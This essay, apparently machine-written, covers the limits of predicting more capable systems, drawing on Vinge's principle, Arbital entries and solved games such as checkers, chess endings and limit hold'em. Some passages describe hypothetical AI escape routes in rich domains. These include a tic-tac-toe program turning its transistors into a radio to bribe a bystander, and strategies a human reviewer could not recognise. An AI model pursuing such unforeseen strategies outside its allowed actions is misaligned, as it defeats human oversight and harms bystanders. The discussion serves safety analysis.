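# Domain richness and the limits of predicting a more capable system

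## What can be predicted about a system more capable than its observer

Predicting the behaviour of more capable systems is a problem in the theory of artificial intelligence and in AI safety. A well-known argument holds that a person or group can't foresee the exact moves of a system that is better than they are at a task, since anyone who could foresee the moves could also play them, and would then be just as good. The argument doesn't apply to every kind of prediction, and it limits prediction much more in some domains (the settings in which a system acts, from a board with nine squares to the internet) than in others.

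Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) uses a drive to the airport to show that a person can foresee the result of a process without foreseeing any of its steps. A passenger is visiting a distant city, and a local friend is driving him through a neighbourhood he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, but he knows before he gets into the car that they will end up at the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of town and took a completely different route.

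A passenger who predicts that a friend will get them to the airport is making an unusual kind of prediction. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from their current positions and running a model forward. Sometimes the intermediate steps can be skipped. For example, a coin that starts on heads and turns over once a minute will show heads after a hundred minutes. But the same shortcut works equally well for minute 37, whereas the passenger can't predict which way the friend will turn at the fifth intersection. The passenger doesn't even need to know where the drive started. On Yudkowsky's account, they need to know that the friend wants them to make the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

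### Actions, outcomes and bounds

An action prediction is a forecast of a system's exact next step, such as a left turn at the next light. The predictor needs to know what situation the system faces and how it chooses, and must be able to work out the choice before the system acts. Familiarity can replace some of this, as it does for a passenger who has taken the same ride every week for a year.

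To predict an outcome, meaning where the process ends, an observer needs to know the system's goal and how competent it is, including relative to whatever stands in its way. Yudkowsky's other example is a game between Garry Kasparov, then the best-known chess champion, and a lesser grandmaster he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for both in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only the probability he assigns to Kasparov winning. A vast number of final positions would fit that prediction, but a loss or a draw would count against it.

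A bound is a claim that some event can't happen, or can't happen more often than a stated rate. If the airport is 30 kilometres away and the car's top speed is 180 kilometres an hour, the passenger can't get there in under ten minutes, whoever is driving and whatever the driver wants. This bound is only as reliable as the predictor's knowledge of the available options and their limits, so it would fail if the driver had a faster helicopter. A bound on a rate, such as the claim that the driver is late for at most one flight in a hundred, requires a record of past drives and a reason to think that tomorrow's drive resembles them.

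Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that the airport drive was remarkable. One pointed out that everybody knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers and no intelligence guides it. Another reader answered that someone with the probabilities for each bounce could work out from those alone that the ball will reach the bottom. Someone with the probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves, the reader argued, would also have to know that he is trying to win in order to predict the result.

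Another reader, from control theory, gave the example of a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, the room will stay at about 20°C, but nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The example makes the distinction between predicting outcomes and predicting actions less mysterious, but also supports it. The temperature holds steady because the heating responds to changing conditions, and the outcome of any system that corrects for disturbances will be easier to predict than the actions that produce it.

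Knowledge of a system's goals and competence can come from its mechanism or its record. An engineer can read a thermostat's mechanism. Almost nobody knows how Kasparov plays so well, so the prediction that he will win rests on his record. A new system may have neither a readable mechanism nor a record, which leaves much less evidence for predicting the outcome. A mistake about the goal also matters more when the system is competent. If the friend secretly wants the passenger to miss the flight, his skill at planning and knowledge of the city make the passenger's prediction worse.

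In intermediate cases, a predictor can recognise competence without knowing the goal. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of a giant alien machine that humans come across by chance. Superconducting cables in the machine would suggest that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently. The humans might then predict some of the means, such as more cables and more power, even if they couldn't guess what the electricity was for.

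### Vinge's rejected story

The claim about exact moves is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In 1962, as a high school senior, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. The plot included experiments on chimpanzees before the human trial, and his younger sister found everything except the chimpanzee dull. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first, he recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, and planned to write "the important story, the one with a human hero" once it had made him famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", which appeared in 1966.

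Vinge later tried to write something like the important story, but Campbell turned it down. According to Vinge's account, which Arbital quotes, Campbell's letter said, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can give a character more knowledge than he has himself, or more time to think (a week's work can go into one quick reply), but he can't write out the plans of someone who sees possibilities that he doesn't. Vinge came to see this as a problem for anyone who tries to describe the future. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel it, as "an opaque wall across the future".

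Vernor Vinge made a strong version of the claim in 2003, when he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the arrival of superhuman intelligence is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. In another interview, with Lightspeed, he said that Mark Twain, if brought forward to the twenty-first century, would need a day or two of explanation and would probably enjoy himself, but that no explanation of the modern world would mean anything to a goldfish.

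Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play at that level, so they couldn't have predicted its exact moves by thinking about the board.

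Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, but they knew that it would try to win. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this state of mind, in which the predictor is less sure of a capable agent's actions and more sure of their outcome, and rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds better than their own. This doesn't contradict Vinge, who was describing a different situation. The confidence about Deep Blue depends on knowing its goal. Vinge had in mind a whole world remade by agents whose goals people might not know, which would leave little basis for predicting outcomes in the same way.

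According to the companion entry *Vingean reflection*, the programmers were confident because they had reasoned about how Deep Blue searched through possible continuations and concluded that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares consider the same problem for an agent that has to judge future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

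The principle applies only to prediction without machine aid. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations with pencil and paper and so obtain the exact move. That is correct, and it would take an unfeasible amount of time. But that person would also be playing at Deep Blue's level, very slowly, so the link between predicting and playing still holds. The objection does show that the limit comes from the predictor's resources, since nothing about the move itself is hidden.

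The argument that a weaker player can't predict a stronger one rules out only exact prediction. Someone who could predict every move a champion would make could play equally well by making those moves, so a weaker player must get some of them wrong. The argument is informal, though people have tried to turn it into a proof, and it doesn't establish how many moves the weaker player must get wrong. Even one could be enough, since a player who foresaw 39 of a champion's 40 moves might still lose every game because of the fortieth. How well people predict in practice therefore has to be measured. The argument also covers only choosing, in settings where carrying out the choice is easy. Foreseeing that a weightlifter will lift 200 kilograms doesn't enable anyone else to lift that weight.

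### Rich domains and closed domains

How much the principle matters depends on the domain. A domain is rich for a given predictor if it is too large and irregular for that predictor to search for the best strategies, and if the predictor can't easily show from the rules it knows that an event is impossible or a goal is out of reach.

Whether either condition holds depends on the predictor. A computer may take a fraction of a second to work through a chess ending that would take a club player all evening. Knowledge of the rules varies too. A modern chemist knows the relevant laws in enough detail to rule out that anyone, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, whereas a medieval alchemist with the same materials couldn't rule it out. Vinge's interview in Lightspeed includes a similar remark from a friend in robotics, who accepted his forecasts except for the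 claim that the future would be unintelligible. The friend said it would be intelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", which he intended to do.

A closed domain is one whose rules list every action that can affect the result, and an open domain has no such list. A closed domain can still be too large to search. Chess as the rulebook describes it is closed, and White has just 20 legal first moves. But if each side makes 40 moves and has 20 options every time, there are 20^80 possible games, or about 10^104, far more than any human could search. The rules still allow some firm bounds. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square stays on light squares for the whole game, whoever is playing. Other questions about what is possible remain hard even with complete rules, such as whether Black can always force a draw. So a predictor can be unable to reliably name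 a chess program's next move and still be certain about many things the program will never do.

Chess becomes a richer domain when it is played at a real table, with two players and a referee. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win that the rulebook doesn't cover. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe him with candy, or drug him. The player could also swap pieces while the opponent is looking away, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. The limit on the bishop's movement no longer holds either, since a hand can put a bishop on any square. The position on the board may be the same in both versions of the game, but more things can affect the result at a real table.

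Arbital claims that nearly all real problems are like this because most things in the world are entangled with many others. The entry, which is unfinished, adds that a connection gives a system an extra option only if the system can control it. A pebble thrown on Earth has some gravitational effect on the Moon, but there seems to be no way to steer anything with it. For working purposes, the entry suggests assigning at least a one-in-three probability that a superintelligence will have strategies people can't imagine, unless its options are about as narrow as reporting whether a mathematical statement follows from the standard axioms of set theory. The entry doesn't derive this figure, which is better read as a rule of caution than as an estimate.

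### Strategies the predictor hasn't imagined

Failing to predict an action is different from failing to imagine it. Someone who can't predict how a fair die will land can still list the six possible results. Similarly, the airport passenger can see every possible turn at each intersection but doesn't know which one is coming. In the worse case, called cognitive uncontainability, the predictor can't imagine all the strategies the system might use.

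A system is usually cognitively uncontainable, meaning that humans can't foresee all its strategies, because it is more intelligent than they are. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system less competent than a human overall can still find unforeseen strategies if it searches a part of the space that humans find hard to think about. On that reading, many anecdotes about programs that surprised their designers are evidence that the programs searched differently, not necessarily that they were more capable. High ability also doesn't guarantee uncontainability, since even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can't surprise an adult with a new strategy if it can act only within the game.

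The strong form of uncontainability concerns strategies that the predictor wouldn't recognise as good even after seeing them. Arbital's example is an eleventh-century householder who wants to cool his house. Running cold river water over nearby surfaces would make sense to him, and he might well think of it himself. But he couldn't tell from a drawing of an air conditioner that it would cool anything, because he doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. Only seeing the machine run, or hearing a long explanation, would change his mind. This matters for anyone who plans to review a system's proposals before it acts, because a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge can read the complete plan and still not foresee its effect.

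Opinions differ on how often people today are in that position. One argument is that people in the eleventh century had the same kind of brain as people now and were wrong about which facts mattered, so it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to have the complete list. Human psychology looks especially likely to hold surprises, because so many ways of influencing people were unexpected when they were discovered. On the other hand, some domains are well understood, and a chemist's confidence about lead and gold is different in kind from a medieval guess. Both arguments seem right about the domains they fit. A system could be strongly uncontainable when it deals with people and quite containable when it deals with ordinary chemistry, and a general verdict on the system would hide this difference.

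### Measuring a prediction

The simplest measure of action prediction is the match rate, the share of decisions in which the predictor names the action that the system takes. It should be compared with the rate expected from random guessing. A match rate of 50% is well above chance when there are 20 legal moves, since guessing yields 5%, but no better than chance when there are two. Forced moves raise the match rate whether or not the predictor has any insight. Ties lower it, because a predictor who understands the position completely will still miss half the time when the system picks at random between two equally good moves.

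Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) gave the example of a student who claims to be 90% sure of each answer on an exam. The student is well calibrated if 90% of the answers are right, but not if only 50% are.

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated while knowing very little. Arbital notes that someone who knows only that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves can give each of them 5% and be certain of perfect calibration, since exactly one of the 20 will occur. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* imagined an experiment that comes out one of three ways, in 60%, 30% and 10% of trials. A forecaster who states 45%, 45% and 10% is also calibrated, because the two outcomes rated at 45% happen 45% of the time on average, but misses that one of them is twice as common as the other.

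Surprise, measured in bits, captures what calibration misses. If the predictor gave probability p to the action that then occurs, the surprise is −log2 p. An action given 50% carries 1 bit, and one given 1% carries about 6.6. A predictor who considers 20 moves equally likely gets log2 20, about 4.3 bits, every time. One who knows something about the system should average less than that. If a predictor's probabilities are right, his average surprise should match the average entropy of his forecasts. If it stays above that, he is overconfident.

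The two measures can disagree about who is the better forecaster. A predictor who always puts 90% on one of 20 moves and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest should expect about 0.9 bits of surprise per move. If his favourite turns up only half the time, his average surprise is about 3.9 bits, so he is badly overconfident. But that is still lower than the 4.3 bits averaged by a perfectly calibrated predictor who gave every move 5%.

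All this applies to single steps, and errors compound over a sequence. If a predictor gets each step right with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting 50 steps in a row right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The forecast is more likely than not to have gone wrong by the seventh step. To have an even chance of getting all 50 right, the predictor would need about 98.6% accuracy at each step.

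Independence between errors is a strong assumption, because some situations are harder than others and errors tend to cluster in them. A predictor who is right on 90% of steps could get 90% of runs completely right, if all his mistakes fell in the other tenth, or none of them, if he made five mistakes in every run of 50 steps. His success also depends on whether he sees what the system actually did before he forecasts the next step. If a passenger has to write out the car's whole route in advance and gets the second turn wrong, his later predictions will be about streets the car isn't on.

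This arithmetic does not apply to the arrival. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* compared the situation to a numerical calculation that approaches the right answer by repeated correction. Someone who tracks the possible error through every operation will get a very wide margin, even though the answer is accurate. The friend corrects his route in a similar way. After a wrong turn or a closed road he picks another street, so the passenger's uncertainty about the turns does not add up to uncertainty about reaching the airport.

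## Small games: tic-tac-toe, checkers and poker

Someone who watches a perfect tic-tac-toe player can list everything that might happen. The players could fill the nine squares in 9! = 362,880 orders, but many games end early, which leaves 255,168 different games. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) counts 5,478 positions that can arise, or 765 if a board and its rotations and reflections count as one.

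A computer can find the result of each tic-tac-toe position by working backward from finished games. It scores a win for X as 1, a draw as 0 and a win for O as −1. An unfinished position with X to move gets the highest score among the positions X can reach, and one with O to move gets the lowest among those O can reach. The empty board scores 0, so two perfect players always draw. Lomont had two programs play each other using the completed table of scores, and they drew all 100,000 games.

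How much a predictor can say about the moves depends on the opening. If X starts in a corner and O replies anywhere except the centre, X can take a second corner on a side of the board where O has no mark, and O has to block between the two. X then takes a third corner that makes two threats at once, and O can stop only one. One of those threats always runs through the centre, so an O there defeats the plan. A perfect O therefore answers a corner opening by taking the centre, and a predictor can forecast that reply with certainty.

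If X starts in the centre, O loses by replying on an edge and draws by replying in any corner. The four corners are rotations of one another, so they are equally good. If O picks one at random, no predictor can expect to match its choice more than 25% of the time, and each reply carries log2 4 = 2 bits of surprise, but the draw is as certain as it was after the corner opening.

These misses occur even when the predictor and the player are equally able. Most adults can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but that doesn't tell them which corner another perfect player will choose. Under Vinge's principle, anyone who can predict a system's moves can play as well as it does, but someone who plays as well as the system may still be unable to predict its moves. To predict the corner, they have to know how the player chooses among equally good moves. The smallest unbeatable program that Lomont found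 is a table of 96 entries, 22 for games in which the program moves first and 74 for games in which it moves second. Anyone who read the table would know all of the program's replies in advance.

Tie-breaking can also affect results against weak opponents. Lomont tested two programs that never lost, each playing second against an opponent that moved at random. One won 77.6% of its games and the other 85.1%. So proving that a player is perfect doesn't establish how often it will win.

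All of this assumes that the program can only mark the board. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The count of 5,478 positions doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the states of the board.

### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many for anyone to tabulate. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues nevertheless proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The project began in 1989, stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard, and resumed in 2001 on faster machines. Those machines took a month to recompute tables that had originally taken seven years.

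The proof combines two searches. The first works backward from the end of the game. The researchers computed the result of every position with one piece on the board, then with two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 39 trillion positions. The second works forward from the starting position until each line of play reaches one of these solved positions. Because players must capture whenever they can, the number of pieces quickly falls to ten.

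A manager program stored the outline of the proof and picked the positions to examine next. It sent these positions to other computers, about 50 in the final year. Each computer first searched a position for about 15 seconds with Chinook, the group's checkers-playing program. This search usually gave only an estimate of which side was ahead. If it didn't settle the position, a second program searched for a proof for about 100 seconds. At first the manager treated large estimated advantages as wins, which produced a rough sketch of the whole proof. It then raised the threshold step by step until only proven results counted.

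The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, about one for every five million in the game. It could be this small because a proof doesn't have to consider every move by both sides. Black moves first in checkers and has seven possible first moves. One of them, written 9–13, allows seven White replies. The researchers had to check all seven to show that 9–13 doesn't lose, but they needed only one that secures a draw to show that it doesn't win against best play. They also needed only one such reply to each of Black's other six first moves to show that none of them wins.

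Errors were a danger in such a long computation. The journalist Kenneth Chang reported that the computers miscopied a single bit every few months, and that the team had to restart calculations from each error they caught. A checkers hobbyist later used a different program to confirm major parts of the proof, but not all of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe checkers as weakly solved, meaning that the result from the starting position is known, along with a strategy for reaching it. In a strongly solved game, the result of every legal position is known. The difference matters when an opponent blunders, because the stored proof may not contain the moves that exploit the mistake.

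The proof that checkers is a draw lets a predictor bound the outcome of a game, because a program that plays from the proof will never lose. This holds against a beginner, a champion, or a machine far more intelligent than any person, as long as both sides keep to the rules. The predictor does not need to know what the opponent will play, since the proof has an answer to every legal reply. Checkers grandmasters had conjectured for decades that the game was a draw, but they had nothing like a proof.

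### Marion Tinsley and the tenth move

In 1990, long before the proof was complete, Marion Tinsley played a fourteen-game match against Chinook and made a forecast about the program. Tinsley had dominated checkers since 1950. He lost between three and five games in the four decades before 1992; the Chinook team's published counts differ.

Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, moved the pieces for the program in its match against Tinsley. In *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) recalls that he had just played Chinook's tenth move in the tenth game when Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that". Chinook was searching twenty moves deep and rated its own position as better. Several moves later it rated the position as equal, and a few moves after that it favoured Tinsley. The Chinook team eventually resigned what was the only decisive game of the match.

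Tinsley wrote in his notes on the game that by move 11 he had seen through to the end and knew he would win. Schaeffer estimates that Chinook would have had to search sixty moves ahead to identify its tenth move as the losing one.

Tinsley's remark at the board is good evidence that he foresaw the outcome, since he made it at once and in front of the programmer, and the game proved him right. The claim that he had seen the whole line to the end comes from his own later account. This is also a single story, and Schaeffer doesn't say whether Tinsley ever made such a remark and was wrong. But it fits Vinge's principle, because Tinsley was a stronger player than Chinook in 1990.

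When Schaeffer asked Tinsley how he did it, Tinsley would say only that he "knew" the right move, often before he had analysed where it led. Schaeffer attributes this to experience, since Tinsley had studied the game intensely for most of his life. A listener who wanted to check the forecast would have had only Tinsley's record to go on.

Tinsley won a longer match against Chinook in 1992 by four games to two, with 33 draws. He withdrew from a third match in 1994 after six draws because he was ill, and he died the following year. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player.

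### Chess endgame tables

Chess remains unsolved, but computers have solved its endings when few enough pieces are left. An endgame table gives the result of every position with a certain set of pieces, including the two kings. The computer builds the table backwards from every checkmate. It first marks each position from which a player can give mate in one move, then each position in which every move by the defender leads to one of those. It continues like this, one move further from mate each time, until it can't mark any more positions. The positions left over are draws.

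A capture leaves fewer pieces and a promotion leaves fewer pawns, so a computer has to build the tables for the resulting positions first. In an example from Lichess' *Op1*, solving one eight-piece ending, with a rook and three pawns against a rook and a pawn, requires tables for 175 eight-piece endings that could arise from it by promotion. Allowing pawns to become only queens would reduce that number to eight, but it would give the wrong result for some positions, because occasionally the only good move is to promote to a lesser piece.

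Chess has about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and about 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. Tables exist for all seven-piece endings. For eight pieces, Lichess, a free chess site, has worked with the physicist Marc Bourzutschky to publish the endings in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way. These endings make up 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

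According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), the longest forced mate in these tables takes 115 moves with five pieces, 262 with six and 549 with seven. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) points out that in the six-piece case White has to find 262 accurate moves, and that in most positions along the way any inaccuracy allows an immediate draw.

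Specialists often prefer to count the moves to conversion, meaning to the next capture or promotion that keeps the win, or to mate if that comes first. Otherwise a few routine captures at the start can inflate a record. By that measure, the record roughly doubled from 243 moves with six pieces to 517 with seven. *Eight-piece tablebases*, an article on Chess.com, describes how people extrapolated this to about a thousand moves for eight pieces. The longest eight-piece win that Bourzutschky had found by 2022 took 584. He hadn't searched every eight-piece ending, so a longer one may exist, but the extrapolation looks doubtful. People who knew the rules completely and had exact results for every smaller case still misjudged how the next case was likely to look.

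A table stores a result and a distance for each position, but doesn't give reasons for them. Players who learn chess from books learn plans, such as driving the enemy king to the edge, and can explain a move by the plan it serves. In the longest wins, hundreds of moves may pass before a player would recognise any progress. ChessBase calls this "god chess" and says the words "better" and "worse" lose their meaning in it, because every position is won, drawn or lost.

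Grandmasters have had mixed results in such endings. In a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, White reached an ending that is a win according to the tables, but the game finished in a draw. Lichess notes that the win is tricky to find even with a chess engine. In a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had only one drawing move, a bishop move to the corner square h1, and analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. Lichess also cites a won ending from the 1990 championship match that White played quite accurately. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often top players find the right moves.

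When only one move wins, someone with a table of solved positions can predict a perfect player's next move by looking it up, even if they have no idea why the move is good. Without the table, even a grandmaster who is told that White will win may be unable to say how.

Even the certainty about the result depends on which rules the table assumes. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The 517-move record is an ending without pawns, and best play goes hundreds of moves without a capture, so the table lists it as a win even though the defender could claim a draw in a tournament.

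### Matching pennies

In all the games so far, a predictor with enough computing power could at least narrow the choice down to the equally good moves. This doesn't help in matching pennies, a much smaller game. Two players each turn a penny to heads or tails and reveal them at the same time. The first player wins if the pennies match and the second wins if they differ, so the first player's task is to predict the second player's action.

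Suppose the second player shows heads with probability p. A first player who knows p can win a share of rounds equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. If p is 0.6, for example, the first player wins 60% of the time by always showing heads. The second player can hold this share to 50% only by making p exactly ½. The first player's strategy then makes no difference, because showing heads with probability q wins with probability ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for every q.

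No predictor, however intelligent, can achieve a match rate above 50% against a player who randomises properly. The player doesn't need to be intelligent, since tossing the penny is enough. Being unable to predict a system's next action is therefore not enough to show that the system is more capable than the predictor.

The predictor still knows the strategy exactly, knows that each round will carry one bit of surprise, and can forecast the total number of wins. Over 1,000 rounds, the first player should win about 500, with roughly a 95% chance of winning between 469 and 531.

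The player's choices must be random to the predictor, since someone who could read the state of the player's random-number generator would win every round. Choosing heads and tails with equal probability is the best strategy only in the sense that no opponent can beat it on average. Against someone who shows heads too often, a player can do better by departing from an even split, but risks becoming predictable too.

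### Limit hold'em poker

Poker players need to randomise for a similar reason. If a player bet only with strong cards, each bet would reveal their strength and opponents would fold. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, two players each hold two private cards and bet in fixed amounts. In 1997 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer judged it unlikely that anyone would ever solve a full-scale poker game. A solution to heads-up limit hold'em appeared in 2015, and *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) later added results from play against people.

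The game has 3.16 × 10^17 possible states, fewer than checkers, but the players can't see each other's cards. Someone who holds a pair of kings has to choose the same way whether the opponent holds aces or nothing. A solution therefore has to give the probability of each action in every situation a player can distinguish, and there are 3.19 × 10^14 of these. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own.

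The program, Cepheus, approached an equilibrium by playing against itself. For each action in each situation, it kept a running total of regret, which measures how much better that action would have done than the program's actual play. In the next round, it chose actions in proportion to these totals. The new method, CFR+, never lets a total fall below zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time comes back into use as soon as it starts to do well. The computation took 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines.

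The resulting strategy only approximates an equilibrium. A perfect opponent who knew it could win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of the stakes) per hand. To decide whether this was small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone playing that perfect counter-strategy for 70 years, twelve hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, which comes to about 61 million hands. Luck in poker is so large that this person would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of being behind, so the researchers call the game "essentially" solved.

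A predictor can know in advance how often Cepheus will make each play. As dealer, Cepheus acts first, and it calls instead of raising or folding only 0.06% of the time, and never more than 0.5% of the time with any particular hand. A predictor who says it won't call will almost always be right. In other situations Cepheus divides its choices more evenly, and even a predictor who knew the whole strategy and could see the cards would often be wrong. An actual opponent can't see Cepheus's cards, which adds a second source of uncertainty.

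Some of Cepheus's betting frequencies surprised experienced players. When dealing, many strong players make the last permitted raise in the first betting round with a wide range of hands. Cepheus makes it less than 0.01% of the time even with two aces, and most often with a pair of twos, at 0.06%. Cepheus is only one near-perfect player, and another equilibrium might use different frequencies, so someone who knows only that a player is perfect can't rely on these figures to predict its play.

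The average result between perfect players, however, is the same in every equilibrium. The dealer wins, on average, between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This advantage cancels out when the players take turns dealing.

Cepheus won an average of about 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand over more than 3.5 million hands against visitors to a website. Many of these visitors were probably weak players, and most left before finishing a match of 100 hands. The researchers therefore took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on one half of their hands and measured them on the other half, so that lucky players wouldn't look skilful. The top fifth still lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 225 for the bottom fifth.

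Cepheus's edge of 0.087 big blinds per hand is too small to predict the winner of a short match with much confidence. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck typically shifts the total over 100 hands by about 50 big blinds, while the edge adds up to 8.7. By a rough calculation, a player from the top fifth would still win about 43% of 100-hand matches. Over 100,000 hands, the edge would reach 8,700 big blinds against typical luck of about 1,600, and a predictor could be practically certain that Cepheus would win.

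The poker results also show that predictions based on a program's match record can mislead. Before Cepheus existed, the same research group entered a series of programs in an annual competition. Its 2009 program did slightly better against Cepheus than its 2008 program, losing 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand instead of 22.5. But its exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent could win from it, had risen from 267 to 441 in the same units. Cepheus plays to avoid losing and doesn't seek out an opponent's weaknesses, so its matches barely revealed the flaw. An observer relying on match results would have thought the 2009 program safer than its predecessor. The researchers could detect the flaw only because they had computed the worst case directly.

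### Rational players who can't learn to predict each other

In ordinary matching pennies, neither player can foresee the other's action, but each can predict the probabilities. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games perfectly rational players can't learn to predict even the probabilities.

Their example replaces the money with prizes. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the pennies differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed which side. The players know their own tastes but not each other's, and they play once a day. Showing heads half the time is no longer the right strategy in general, because each player's right probabilities depend on how much the other likes the prizes.

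Suppose first that the players care only about today's round. If A is confident that B will show tails, A will show tails too. But if B is also good at predicting, she foresees this and shows heads, so A's forecast is wrong. For both players to predict well, at least one of them has to randomise.

A player who always takes the better option will randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, B will randomise only if 0.127 times her utility from buying a cone, plus 0.873 times her utility from eating chips, equals the corresponding sum for drinking a coke and buying a shake. Her tastes were fixed before the game began and could have taken any value in a continuous range. Only finitely many histories of play are possible by a given day, so she could have reached only finitely many forecasts. The probability that her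 tastes fit one of the resulting equations exactly is zero. So on any given day at least one player is forecasting badly.

The economist James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for short-sighted players. Foster and Young extended the result to players who care about the future, which is harder because such players could base their moves on each other's past behaviour in complicated ways. They proved that if both players learned to predict each other, there would have to be long stretches in which both randomise every day, which again would require payoffs that occur with probability zero.

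The theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action some chance of being played. Before play starts, each payoff changes by a small random amount, and only the player who receives that payoff learns its new value. Both players know how these amounts are distributed. They then repeat the game forever, learn only from the actions they see, and always choose whatever maximises their expected payoff given their forecasts, with later payoffs counting for less. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecast probabilities shrinks to zero, so occasional bad forecasts don't count as failure.

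Neither player in this theorem is more capable than the other, and more computing power wouldn't help them. A forecast changes what the forecaster does, and the opponent sees this and behaves differently in response. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved that players do learn to predict if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is really using. John Nachbar objected that this condition is hard to meet. If each player starts out believing that the other is tossing a coin with some unknown bias, each will respond by choosing heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, so neither will behave like the coin the other expected.

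The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of perfect rationality. It doesn't apply to a player who is willing to randomise whenever heads and tails are nearly equal in value, because that player doesn't need the values to be exactly equal. It also doesn't apply to anyone who can find out the opponent's payoffs by some means other than watching the game.

An outside observer may make better forecasts than the players. Foster and Young describe players who each assume that the other will show heads as often as in the past, and who choose the best response to that. In games like matching pennies, the long-run share of heads then approaches its equilibrium value. The observer could forecast that share correctly while the players kept forecasting the next day's play badly.

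## Chess engines and the grandmasters who try to guess their moves

A weak chess player who faces Deep Blue can still estimate, at every turn, how likely it is to make each legal move. Arbital uses these estimates to define an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using those probabilities. If the player gives a bishop move a 30% probability, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time.

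His forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. Suppose that on each turn he assigns a total probability of 5% to moves that look like blunders, because he can't rule out that Deep Blue would play them for a good reason he has missed. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of playing at least one such move, and most of these moves will be as bad as they look.

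A simplified position shows where the difference comes from. Deep Blue can make a quiet move, which gives it a 50% chance of winning, or sacrifice its queen. The weak player thinks there is a 10% chance that the sacrifice wins by force and a 90% chance that it loses. He assumes that Deep Blue can tell which, so he predicts a 10% chance that it will sacrifice and a 90% chance that it will make the quiet move. He then puts Deep Blue's chance of winning at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55%. RandomBlue sacrifices just as often, but it chooses at random, whether or not the sacrifice works. Its chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46%.

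If Deep Blue plays the sacrifice, its estimated chance of winning rises from 55% to 100%, because it would have made the quiet move if the sacrifice didn't work. If RandomBlue plays it, the estimate falls from 46% to 10%, and the opponent has been lucky. An unlikely move from Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent because Deep Blue compared the move with all the others and rated it highest, so the opponent has probably missed something.

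The weak player can also learn about the moves Deep Blue passed over. If Deep Blue makes the quiet move, he learns that the sacrifice would have failed, but he learns nothing about the sacrifice when RandomBlue makes the same move.

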